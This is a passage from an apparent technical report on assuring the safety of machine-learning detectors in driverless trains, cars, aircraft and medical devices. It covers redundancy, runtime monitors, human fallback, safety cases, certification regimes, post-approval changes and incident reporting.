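Results from a driving simulator are similar. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) started with one detector that made errors on about 19 percent of objects, counting both misses and false detections, and then added four detectors of different designs. All five were wrong on the same objects about 4 percent of the time. If they had failed independently, each as often as the first, that figure would have been roughly 0.03 percent.

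How much a second detector helped depended on which two were paired. Two detectors from the YOLO family shared errors on about 16 percent of objects, so the second added very little. The best pair, which had different designs, shared errors on 7 percent. Running one detector on images from five cameras mounted within 1.2 metres of one another left errors on about 10 percent.

No voting rule can correctly classify an object that every detector gets wrong, and a real rule will do worse than these figures because it will also make some mistakes when the detectors disagree. Braking whenever any detector reports a person will cause more unnecessary stops, while braking only when all of them agree will miss more people.

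Using different kinds of sensor is more promising. Gottschalk and colleagues found that giving the networks different views of an object, a crude stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more efficiently than the other methods, but not enough to get the full benefit of independence. In tests of real pedestrian detectors, *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that the performance of camera-based models depended more on distance and apparent size, and that of lidar-based models more on how fast the person was moving. Each type could cover some of the other's weaknesses, though a distant person lying still on the track might be hard for both to detect.

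Sensors can also share a fault that is unrelated to the scene they record. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), software faults such as frozen or delayed images corrupt sensor data before the system combines it. Adding more sensors does not help if the same faulty program processes all their data.

### Putting a monitor around the detector

A runtime monitor is a simpler component that checks another component's output during operation and overrides any output that breaks a limit. Littlewood and Rushby give aircraft as an example, along with heart pacemakers in which a basic hardware circuit backs up more complex software. Monitors are attractive for machine learning because engineers can write and trace them like any other program. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) describes an arrangement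 in which the monitor takes on the model's integrity level and the model needs only ordinary quality management. The two must be sufficiently independent, with no shared cause of failure and no way for a failure in one to spread to the other.

Carmakers can split requirements in a similar way through ASIL decomposition. ISO 26262 permits these combinations, where QM stands for ordinary quality management:

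| Original requirement | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
| ASIL C | C + QM, or B + A |
| ASIL B | B + QM, or A + A |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0 and the ASILs as 1 to 4, each pair adds up to the original level. The split reduces the rigour required in development, but the numerical target for random hardware failures still applies to the whole.

A carmaker can pair a trained detector at QM with a hand-written monitor at ASIL D only if each can meet the safety requirement by itself. If the requirement is to brake for people, the monitor must also detect people, and nobody can write a rule by hand that does this.

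The table shows what a simple monitor could do with the detector's output.

| What goes wrong | A simple check | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| The camera keeps sending the same image | Each image must carry a new time stamp | Yes, if the fault also freezes the time stamp |
| The model reports a person nine metres tall | Compare the size of the box with the distance | Yes |
| A person vanishes from the middle of the track | Compare with the previous images | Usually |
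| The model reports a person who isn't there | Look for sudden or impossible movement | Sometimes |
| The model never notices the person | None, because "path clear" is a normal output | No |

The bottom row contains the most dangerous failure. More elaborate monitors also miss it if they rely on the same list of objects. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, calculates the distance a car must keep from other road users, but only from those the car has detected.

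Using earlier images helps only if the model detected the object in at least one of them, and then only for a while. In a scenario described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software drops the vehicle after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten images a second, those five misses would give a monitor half a second to act.

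To catch a complete miss, the monitor needs its own source of information. On the train, a lidar could check whether anything solid stands in the space the train is about to pass through, without recognising what it is. This is closer to Sizewell's hard-wired system because the rule is simple enough to write down. But if the lidar reaches only 150 metres, a train braking at 0.7 metres per second squared has to stay below about 52 km/h to stop in time. The operator would have to accept lower speeds to get a check that engineers can verify.

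The monitor will also make mistakes. If it wrongly rejects one image in a million at 30 images a second, it will stop the train about once every nine hours. This would infuriate passengers, and on a motorway the same false alarm could cause a fatal crash. Designers can make the monitor less sensitive, but then it will miss more real failures.

### People as the backup

When the automatic safeguards fail, many designs rely on a person. How well this works depends largely on how much time the person has to respond and what they were doing beforehand.

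| Who takes over | Time available | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor control room crew | Often half an hour or more | Working out what has happened from many alarms |
| Airline pilots | Seconds to minutes | Rare failures and misleading instruments |
| Clinicians | Seconds for a ventilator, days for a scan | A tendency to accept the machine's answer |
| Drivers | Often a few seconds | Attention that wanders while the car drives itself |
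| Remote train supervisors | Too little to brake for a person; minutes once the train has stopped | A limited view, and possibly several trains to watch |

Nuclear engineers give operators the most time to respond. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, a plant's safety systems should keep it within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators. Operators can use that time to diagnose the problem while the automatic systems handle anything that needs a faster response.

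Pilots have less time, but they train for failures in simulators and normally work in pairs. The crew of the Boeing 777 that left Perth with a faulty accelerometer recovered by disconnecting the autopilot, overriding the automatic commands and using information from air traffic control. They could recover this way only because the design allowed manual override. The pilots of the A320 at Warsaw did not have that option, and the crews of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed had to work out within moments why the nose kept going down.

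Clinicians often have time to think but can still make mistakes when they review AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 45 percent. A human reviewer adds little protection against an AI system's errors if the reviewer has already seen the system's answer.

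Drivers have the hardest job as a human fallback. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h and could have stopped in less than a third of the remaining distance.

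The software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was moving into the car's path. It had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay that Uber had introduced because of false alarms.

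The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, which could have acted as an independent monitor. Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving system was in control, partly to avoid interference between the two radars. Uber had also recently reduced the crew from two people to one, so the only human fallback was an operator who was looking down at her phone until about a second before the crash.

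The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Both findings seem fair, since she should have been watching the road, but Uber should have expected that anyone alone for hours in a car that drove itself would sometimes stop watching.

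Ordinary drivers have the same problem. In 2024 the US road safety regulator closed an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to supervise. The regulator identified 211 frontal crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The same year, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rated 14 such systems on how well they kept drivers attentive and prevented misuse, and gave 11 a poor rating and none a good one. A carmaker that counts on the driver to catch nine in ten of its detector's misses should therefore measure that rate with drivers who have used the system for months, since a new user is likely to be more alert.

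If a driverless train fails to detect a person on the track, a remote supervisor cannot stop it in time. If noticing the danger and sending a command take ten seconds, a train at 120 km/h travels 330 metres before it begins to brake, and it needs almost 800 more to stop. The supervisor is much more useful after the train has stopped for something, when there is time to look through the cameras, decide whether the obstacle was a person or a plastic bag, and let the train continue.

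## Safety cases and who judges them

By this stage, the team behind the train's obstacle detector has a hazard analysis, a safety target, test results and several safeguards. Someone still has to decide whether these make the train safe enough to carry passengers. In many industries, the company first has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

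### What a safety case contains

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "the driverless train is acceptably safe for people on the line". Engineers break this claim down into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test report. They then give an argument for why the smaller claims together justify the main one. They also state the context, which is where and when the claim applies, and the assumptions, which they rely on without proving.

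A small safety case for the train might look like this:

```
MAIN CLAIM: the driverless train is acceptably safe for people on the line
│  Context: one branch line, in daylight, at up to 70 km/h
│  Assumption: the train meets a person on the track once in 2,000 hours
│  Argument: the train avoids the collisions it can avoid if it detects
│            people, has room to stop, and stops when equipment fails
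├─ CLAIM 1: the detector misses no more than one person in 10,000
│     Evidence: 46,000 staged encounters without a miss
├─ CLAIM 2: the train can stop within the 300 metres the camera covers
│     Evidence: brake tests on wet rails
└─ CLAIM 3: the train stops if the camera or the computer fails
      Evidence: tests in which engineers cut the power and the data cable
```

An assessor should notice a gap under claim 1. The staged encounters used dummies, so they support the claim only if a detector that finds the dummies will also find the people who walk on this line. The case needs another claim that it will, with its own evidence, perhaps from cameras on trains that still have drivers.

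The main claim also depends on the assumption about how often the train meets someone on the line. If people started using the line as a short cut to a new housing estate, the train might meet someone once every 200 hours. The detector could then miss no more than one person in 100,000 to keep the collision rate the same. The test report would still be accurate, but it would no longer support the main claim.

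In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace this structure to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 work on informal logic. Engineers usually draw it as a diagram, in Goal Structuring Notation or Claim Argument Evidence. They can also reuse patterns, such as a standard argument that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, but Habli and colleagues found few reports of companies doing so.

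### From reactors to driverless cars

The nuclear industry began writing safety cases in the 1950s, and British law has required them from nuclear sites for decades. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988, when explosions and fire on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation and that a regulator examine it. Wilkinson, who worked for the offshore regulator after the disaster, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that rulemaking could never have kept up with the technology. Cullen still wanted some fixed rules, so British platforms have these as well as safety cases.

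Britain began requiring safety cases from its railway companies in 1994, and its defence ministry adopted them for military equipment. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that EN 50129 requires a safety case for railway systems and ISO 26262 for cars, and that medical devices increasingly need one too. AI companies have recently started writing safety cases for general-purpose models.

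UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies the idea to products that operate without human supervision. It lists subjects the safety case must address and mistakes engineers often make. The developer of the car's detector might have to explain how it handles a dirty lens or a person in an unusual costume, or justify leaving the subject out. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no specific tests. Someone independent of the development team assesses the case. UL 4600 is voluntary, and a company could address every listed subject with poor arguments.

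The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations approved rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026 that require a safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life. They must also show that their simulators and other tests are credible, record safety-relevant data in each vehicle, and keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the safety case they submit must contain claims, arguments and evidence.

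According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests. To win approval, a carmaker therefore has to argue that the detector will work throughout its operational design domain (ODD), not just show that the car stops for a dummy on a test track.

The system must also drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, since nobody collects separate crash statistics for careful drivers.

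The forum adopted the rules under two treaties, and they take effect differently under each. Countries in the 1998 agreement, including the United States, are expected to start incorporating the rules into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of the new regulation on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. An official told AFP that the forum expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

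### Aviation's list of objectives

A company that wants approval for airborne software shows that it has met the DO-178C objectives for the software's level (71 at level A). It does not normally have to write an argument that the software is safe. Rushby, in *Safety Cases for Certification*, points out that standards usually specify only the evidence and leave the claims and arguments implicit, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence serves its purpose. For example, tests that achieve MC/DC could be evidence of good testing or of good requirements.

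A fixed list has advantages. Two inspectors will probably agree on whether the tests ran every line of code, but they may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. A company also can't leave out an objective just because it would be awkward to meet. Wilkinson thinks fixed rules suit the US Navy's nuclear submarines because there are only a few classes, all run by one organisation. Oil platforms vary much more in design and risk, and many companies operate them.

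Trained detectors are more like oil platforms, because nobody has a list of objectives that reliably produces a safe detector. It therefore makes sense to ask each developer why its own evidence is enough, but this also lets the developer of a bad detector try to write a persuasive argument for it.

### Leveson's objection and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, centred a well-known critique on this, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for a conclusion already reached. An engineer who has to support claim 1 may stage encounters that the detector is likely to handle, or blame a miss on a badly placed dummy. Engineers already try to build safe systems, so Leveson thinks safety analysts contribute more by trying to show that a system is unsafe. Hobbs cites research suggesting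 that writing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounts in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe. The fleet's safety case, completed about 18 months earlier, had missed the danger.

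*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

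The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to inquiry extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was much weaker evidence than it seemed. If the fleet had flown 400,000 hours without such a fire, the formula for failure-free testing would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that such fires occurred less than once in about 130,000 hours.

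BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but the ministry accepted the work with little challenge. The inquiry regretted that neither the ministry nor QinetiQ had asked "some intelligent questions", as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and written by people who knew the aircraft, but did not recommend abolishing them. The inquiry proposed calling them "risk cases" because they are about "managing risk, not assuming safety", as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025).

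### What the studies measured

Leveson also states that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gives no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore regime, so this is not a neutral view. The comparison would prove little in any case, because offshore drilling is dangerous with or without a safety case.

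Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, say the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor. They regard accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. The main review they discuss relied on published literature and on interviews with practitioners about their own experience.

A 2003 literature review for Britain's safety regulator, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that the safety case rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners, who found safety cases useful for communicating across disciplines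 but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced people.

None of these studies measured whether safety cases reduced accidents. Measuring this would be very difficult, because major accidents are rare and no company would pay to develop the same train twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues think researchers should compare safety cases with alternatives, such as strict standards for each kind of product. DO-178C has not passed such a test either.

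### Keeping the argument honest

Wilkinson proposes a strong regulator to counter confirmation bias. The British and Australian offshore regimes depend on officials who rigorously challenge what companies write. This seems necessary but not sufficient, since the Nimrod had an independent adviser too. Reviewers also need enough knowledge and authority to reject a case.

Bias may not be unique to safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a safety specialist replying to Leveson on a mailing list reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment to both civil aviation authorities and safety case assessors. The specialist saw no systematic bias in how the assessors worked. This is one person's impression, but applicants for aviation approval clearly also want to pass.

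Developers can also include their doubts, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call "defeaters", in the safety case. For the train, one defeater might be that the dummies all stand upright, but a person on the track may be lying down. The developers then have to answer the doubt with evidence, restrict the train's use or admit that the doubt remains. An assessor can add more defeaters. This brings some of Leveson's search for danger into the safety case, although a biased author may still choose doubts that are easy to answer.

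Some researchers want to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Suppose the engineers are 95 percent confident in each of the three claims about the train. Each claim leaves a 5 percent doubt, so the doubts total at most 15 percent, and the engineers can be at least 85 percent confident that all three claims are true. However, someone has to supply the 95 percent figures, and the calculation leaves out any claim the engineers forgot.

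A NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, found little evidence that any of these techniques would give practitioners trustworthy results. Proponents usually supported a technique with an example that produced a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment. An assessor can't do much with a confidence figure of 85 percent. A list of doubts is probably more useful, because the assessor can investigate each one, such as whether a system for detecting people recognises them when they are lying down.

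### Who decides

The industries also differ in who examines the evidence and whom those people work for.

| | Who examines the evidence | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation** | In the US, largely the maker's own engineers, whom the FAA has authorised to act for it | FAA or EASA, by certifying the aircraft type | The engineers depend on the maker for their jobs |
| **Railways (Europe)** | An independent assessor, usually paid by the supplier or operator | A rail authority | Few assessors know both railways and machine learning |
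| **Nuclear power (Britain)** | The licensee's own reviewers, then the regulator's inspectors | The regulator gives permission, but the licensee remains responsible | The licensee knows its plant much better than the regulator |
| **Medical devices (EU)** | A notified body, an organisation that a government has designated | The notified body, by issuing a certificate | The maker chooses and pays it |
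| **Medical devices (US)** | FDA staff | FDA | Many reviews only compare the device with an older one |
| **Cars (US)** | The maker | The maker; NHTSA can order a recall later | No federal official has to approve the car before sale |

The FDA clears most devices with AI by checking that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. This resembles the French GAMAB rule for railways, and both approaches can make a new system look acceptable when the reference system is unsuitable.

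The federal standards American carmakers must meet leave out much of what matters in a driverless car. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive. According to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), by the US law firm Covington, the cars would still have to stop within the required distance. But the standard does not address whether they brake at the right moment, which NHTSA treats as a separate question about the driving system. A car with good brakes could therefore meet the standard even if its detector misses pedestrians.

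The new UN rules would address that question, but they have no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts them through rulemaking. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a bill still pending in Congress in June, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. At a hearing reported by Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that companies would not have to submit their cases routinely. If no regulator asks for a case, a weak one could go unread until after a crash.

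### How approval failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which crashed twice, had been approved under one of the most respected regimes in any industry. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both accidents the sensor in use gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

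Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition, two steps below catastrophic. Certification rules allow a single failure to cause a major condition but not a catastrophic one, so MCAS could not have depended on one sensor if Boeing had classified the activation as catastrophic.

The lower class rested on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In a real aircraft, the same reading also triggered a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the test pilots had a much easier problem than the crews who died.

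During development, Boeing also raised the maximum distance MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees so that the system would work at low speeds.

The FAA delegated much of the approval work to authorised Boeing engineers. In 2019 an international panel of aviation authorities reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about how MCAS worked. Those officials were responsible for training requirements.

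Delegation can be reasonable. The FAA has relied on it for decades because it could not employ enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft, and airline safety improved greatly over that time. But regulators concentrate on the functions with the highest hazard classes, so once Boeing had classified the MCAS failure too low, FAA specialists had less reason to examine it and discover the mistake.

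A safety case might have helped by making Boeing write down its assumption that pilots would respond in time despite several other alarms. An outside assessor could then have asked for a realistic test. But the engineers who believed the assumption would also have written the case, and the Nimrod's reviewers failed to challenge a similar belief.

The taxiing detector's DAL C grade has the same weakness, because it assumes that two pilots will notice what the detector misses. The applicant should test that assumption while the pilots are busy with radio calls and checklists.

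Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only when both show too steep an angle, and only once each time that happens. In December 2020, the US Congress gave the FAA more control over which company engineers act on its behalf and banned interference with their work.

### Where the EU AI Act fits in

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) adds further requirements but leaves most approvals with the existing authorities. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a product that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws, or a safety component of such a product. An emergency braking detector is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent harm. Developers of high-risk AI have to manage its risks, control their data, keep records and provide for human oversight, among other duties.

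How these duties apply depends on which section of the Act's Annex I lists the law covering the product. If that law is in Section A, the Act applies directly alongside it. If it is in Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, but the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for the industry.

| | How the Act applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Directly, alongside medical device law (Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
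| Aircraft, cars and trains | Through future rules under each industry's own law (Section B) | No single date |
| Machinery | Through requirements that the EU must add to machinery law (Section B) | By 2 August 2028 |
| Nuclear power | Not in Annex I, but AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity can be high-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

These dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026, because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. The amendment also moved machinery from Section A to Section B to avoid overlapping rules.

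The maker of an AI system that reads mammograms will therefore have to satisfy both the AI Act and medical device law, and its notified body may have to assess compliance with both. The EU can waive duties under the Act where medical device law already gives equal protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. The makers of the three obstacle detectors will still apply to their usual vehicle, rail and aviation authorities.

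## Changes after approval and learning from accidents

An approval applies to the version of a product that the assessors examined. Suppose the driverless train's detector misses a track worker who is lying down, and the detector's maker retrains the model on images of people in that position. The new model may well be better, but nobody has assessed it, so someone has to decide whether the old approval still holds.

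### Who has to approve a change

An aircraft type or a nuclear plant may go through thousands of changes, too many for a regulator to examine individually. Companies therefore sort changes by their effect on safety and seek approval only for those with larger effects.

| | How companies sort changes | What a larger change requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Aviation** | A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. All others are major. | The authority's approval, or a new type certificate for a very extensive redesign |
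| **Nuclear power (US)** | The operator answers eight questions, such as whether the change could lead to a malfunction with a new kind of result. | A licence amendment, if any answer is yes |
| **Nuclear power (Britain)** | The operator grades a change by the harm it could do if someone designed it or carried it out badly. | The regulator's agreement, for the most serious grades |
| **Railways (EU)** | The company considers the consequences of failure, novelty, complexity, ease of monitoring, reversibility and other recent changes. | A full risk assessment, which an independent body checks |
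| **Cars (UN rules)** | The maker checks whether a software update affects anything in the type approval. | An extension of the approval before the update goes out |
| **Cars (US)** | No federal test applies before release. | Nothing in advance, but a recall if the update creates a safety defect |
| **Medical devices (US)** | The maker asks whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. | A new submission to the FDA, unless an approved plan covers the change |

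The company usually sorts its own changes, so a mistake can keep a dangerous change from reaching the regulator's specialists, much as Boeing's low hazard classification did with MCAS. The 737 MAX was itself a change to an aircraft type that the FAA first approved in 1967.

On the train, the retrained detector would almost certainly count as a significant change, because a failure could kill someone, the technology is new, and nobody would notice most misses. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) reports that railway companies update safety-critical software only every several months or years because reassessment is slow. An American carmaker could send a retrained detector to every car over the air within days, whether the update fixes a fault or introduces one.

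### A change plan, step by step

The FDA's predetermined change control plans are a compromise between these two extremes. The manufacturer submits a plan for future changes when it first applies for approval, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them, and their likely impact. The manufacturer can then make each listed change without another submission.

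A hypothetical program checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs so that radiologists can read the urgent ones first. Its maker has trained it on images from fixed scanners and expects hospitals to want to use it with portable scanners too.

1. **Describe the change.** The maker plans to retrain the model on images from portable scanners. The program's purpose and the patients it serves stay the same. Extending it to children would fall outside this plan.
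2. **Write the protocol.** The maker will collect images from at least seven hospitals and keep those from two of them for testing. On portable scanners, the model must find at least 90 percent of collapsed lungs, even at the bottom of the 95 percent confidence interval. On fixed scanners, it must do no worse than the version the FDA approved, within a stated margin.
3. **Assess the impact.** Retraining could make the model worse on fixed scanners or cause more false alarms, which would delay other urgent patients. The maker explains which tests would reveal each problem.
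4. **Get approval.** The FDA reviews the plan along with the original device.
5. **Retrain and test.** A year later, the new model finds 376 of 400 collapsed lungs on portable scanners, or 94 percent. The confidence interval runs from about 91 to 96 percent, so the model passes.
6. **Release and monitor.** The maker tells hospitals what has changed and watches the results. If the model had failed the test, hospitals would have kept the old version.

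Whether an update passes depends on the size of the test set and the version it is compared with. With only 100 collapsed lungs in the test set, the interval around the same 94 percent would reach down to about 87 percent, and the model would fail. If each update only had to come within one percentage point of the previous version, rather than the originally approved one, ten updates could lose ten points without breaking the rule.

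A railway could copy this approach, but its tests would take much longer. If the maker had to repeat the full 160 days of staged encounters for every update to the driverless train's detector, it could release about two updates a year. The X-ray program needs far fewer cases because its target is 90 percent and a radiologist still reads every image.

### Why retraining is closer to a new design

When engineers correct the braking-distance formula in the train's controller, they can trace which requirements and tests depend on it. They repeat those tests, along with some wider checks, and keep the rest of the evidence. Retraining the detector, by contrast, can alter every weight, and engineers cannot trace which people the new weights affect.

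An improved average can hide new failures. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 people in the test images and the new one misses 80. If only 40 people are on both lists, the update has fixed 60 misses and created 40 new ones. Those 40 might all be children in raincoats, whom the old detector always found. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) warns that even benign updates can cause severe side effects, including catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses something it learned before. It proposes calculating a range of weights within which a chosen safety property provably holds, and restricting retraining to that range. This could help, but engineers first have to express the property mathematically, which they can't do for "recognises people".

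Retraining still takes less work than starting again, because the hazard analysis, the operational design domain and the labelling rules can carry over. Zeller and colleagues expect trained models to need frequent updates, since operators will discover anomalies, surroundings will change and new laws may require new tests. In their proposed process for trains, the new model first runs in "shadow mode", where engineers record its output but it does not control the train. It then controls a train on test tracks, and an independent assessor examines the updated safety case before release. They hope to automate much of this process, which would speed up the paperwork and simulations, but engineers would still have to wait for unusual cases of people on the line.

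### Learning in service

A model that learned in service would change without any of these steps. Aviation's current guidance excludes such models. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) also excludes them, because they add "another layer of substantial complexity". *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) points out that learning in operation can invalidate a safety case that an assessor has already accepted.

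If the detectors on 1,000 trains each learned from their own line, they would soon all be different, and a test of one would prove little about the others. After an accident, investigators would need a copy of the exact model that was running. The detector would also have trouble learning from its most dangerous mistakes, because when it misses a trespasser who steps clear in time, nothing labels the image as a miss.

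The exclusion may not be permanent. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before deployment, from "learning" AI, for which it wants extra monitoring and continued safety evaluation during operation. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023) proposes a design for military systems that combines monitoring, retraining and repeated certification.

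In *Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems*, Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2022) looked for lessons in six domains outside the car industry: adaptive flight control in aviation, autonomous ships, automated trains, medical devices, nuclear control systems and autonomous weapons. They concluded that traditional rules do not readily support systems that use machine learning to change safety-critical behaviour after entering the market, and that this problem is not unique to cars. They also warned that some lessons would not transfer to roads.

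In their review, Ballingall and colleagues found no specific requirements or guidance on whether a system should be allowed to make safety-critical changes online, meaning by itself during operation and within boundaries set in advance, or only offline, under human oversight. They said this question needed more research. They then interviewed experts from regulators and industry for *Safety assurance for automated driving systems that can adapt using machine learning* (2023). The experts strongly supported changes within approved boundaries but disagreed about whether a person should oversee them. Ballingall and colleagues also expected the boundaries to be difficult to define.

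That difficulty seems decisive for a detector. If a car adjusted its following distance between two and three seconds, engineers could test the whole range beforehand, but a detector's millions of weights have no similar range to test. The FDA's plans work because the maker tests each new model before patients depend on it. The agency allows for updates that a device applies automatically, but the maker still has to specify how it will validate them.

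### How industries learn from failures

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA responded with a confidential reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. It has received about two million, and it removes names before sharing them. The FAA also waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days and no accident or crime occurred. NASA runs a similar scheme for some American railways, and British rail workers can report to an independent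 service called CIRAS.

The nuclear industry missed a warning too. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. Eighteen months later, much the same happened at Three Mile Island, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and part of the core melted. American utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to review each site. A world association followed after Chernobyl. Utilities have a strong reason to help one another, because an accident at one plant can lead governments to close others.

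| Source of lessons | Who collects them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accident investigations in aviation and rail | Independent bodies, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board | They usually need an accident or a serious near miss |
| Confidential reports in aviation and rail | A body that cannot punish the reporter | People choose what to report, so the totals do not measure how often something happens |
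| Peer reviews of nuclear plants | Associations of operators | The public cannot check most of the findings |
| Adverse-event reports on medical devices | The FDA, from makers and hospitals | Someone has to notice that the device contributed |
| Crash reports on automated vehicles in the US | NHTSA, from the companies | They cover only crashes, and the company writes them |

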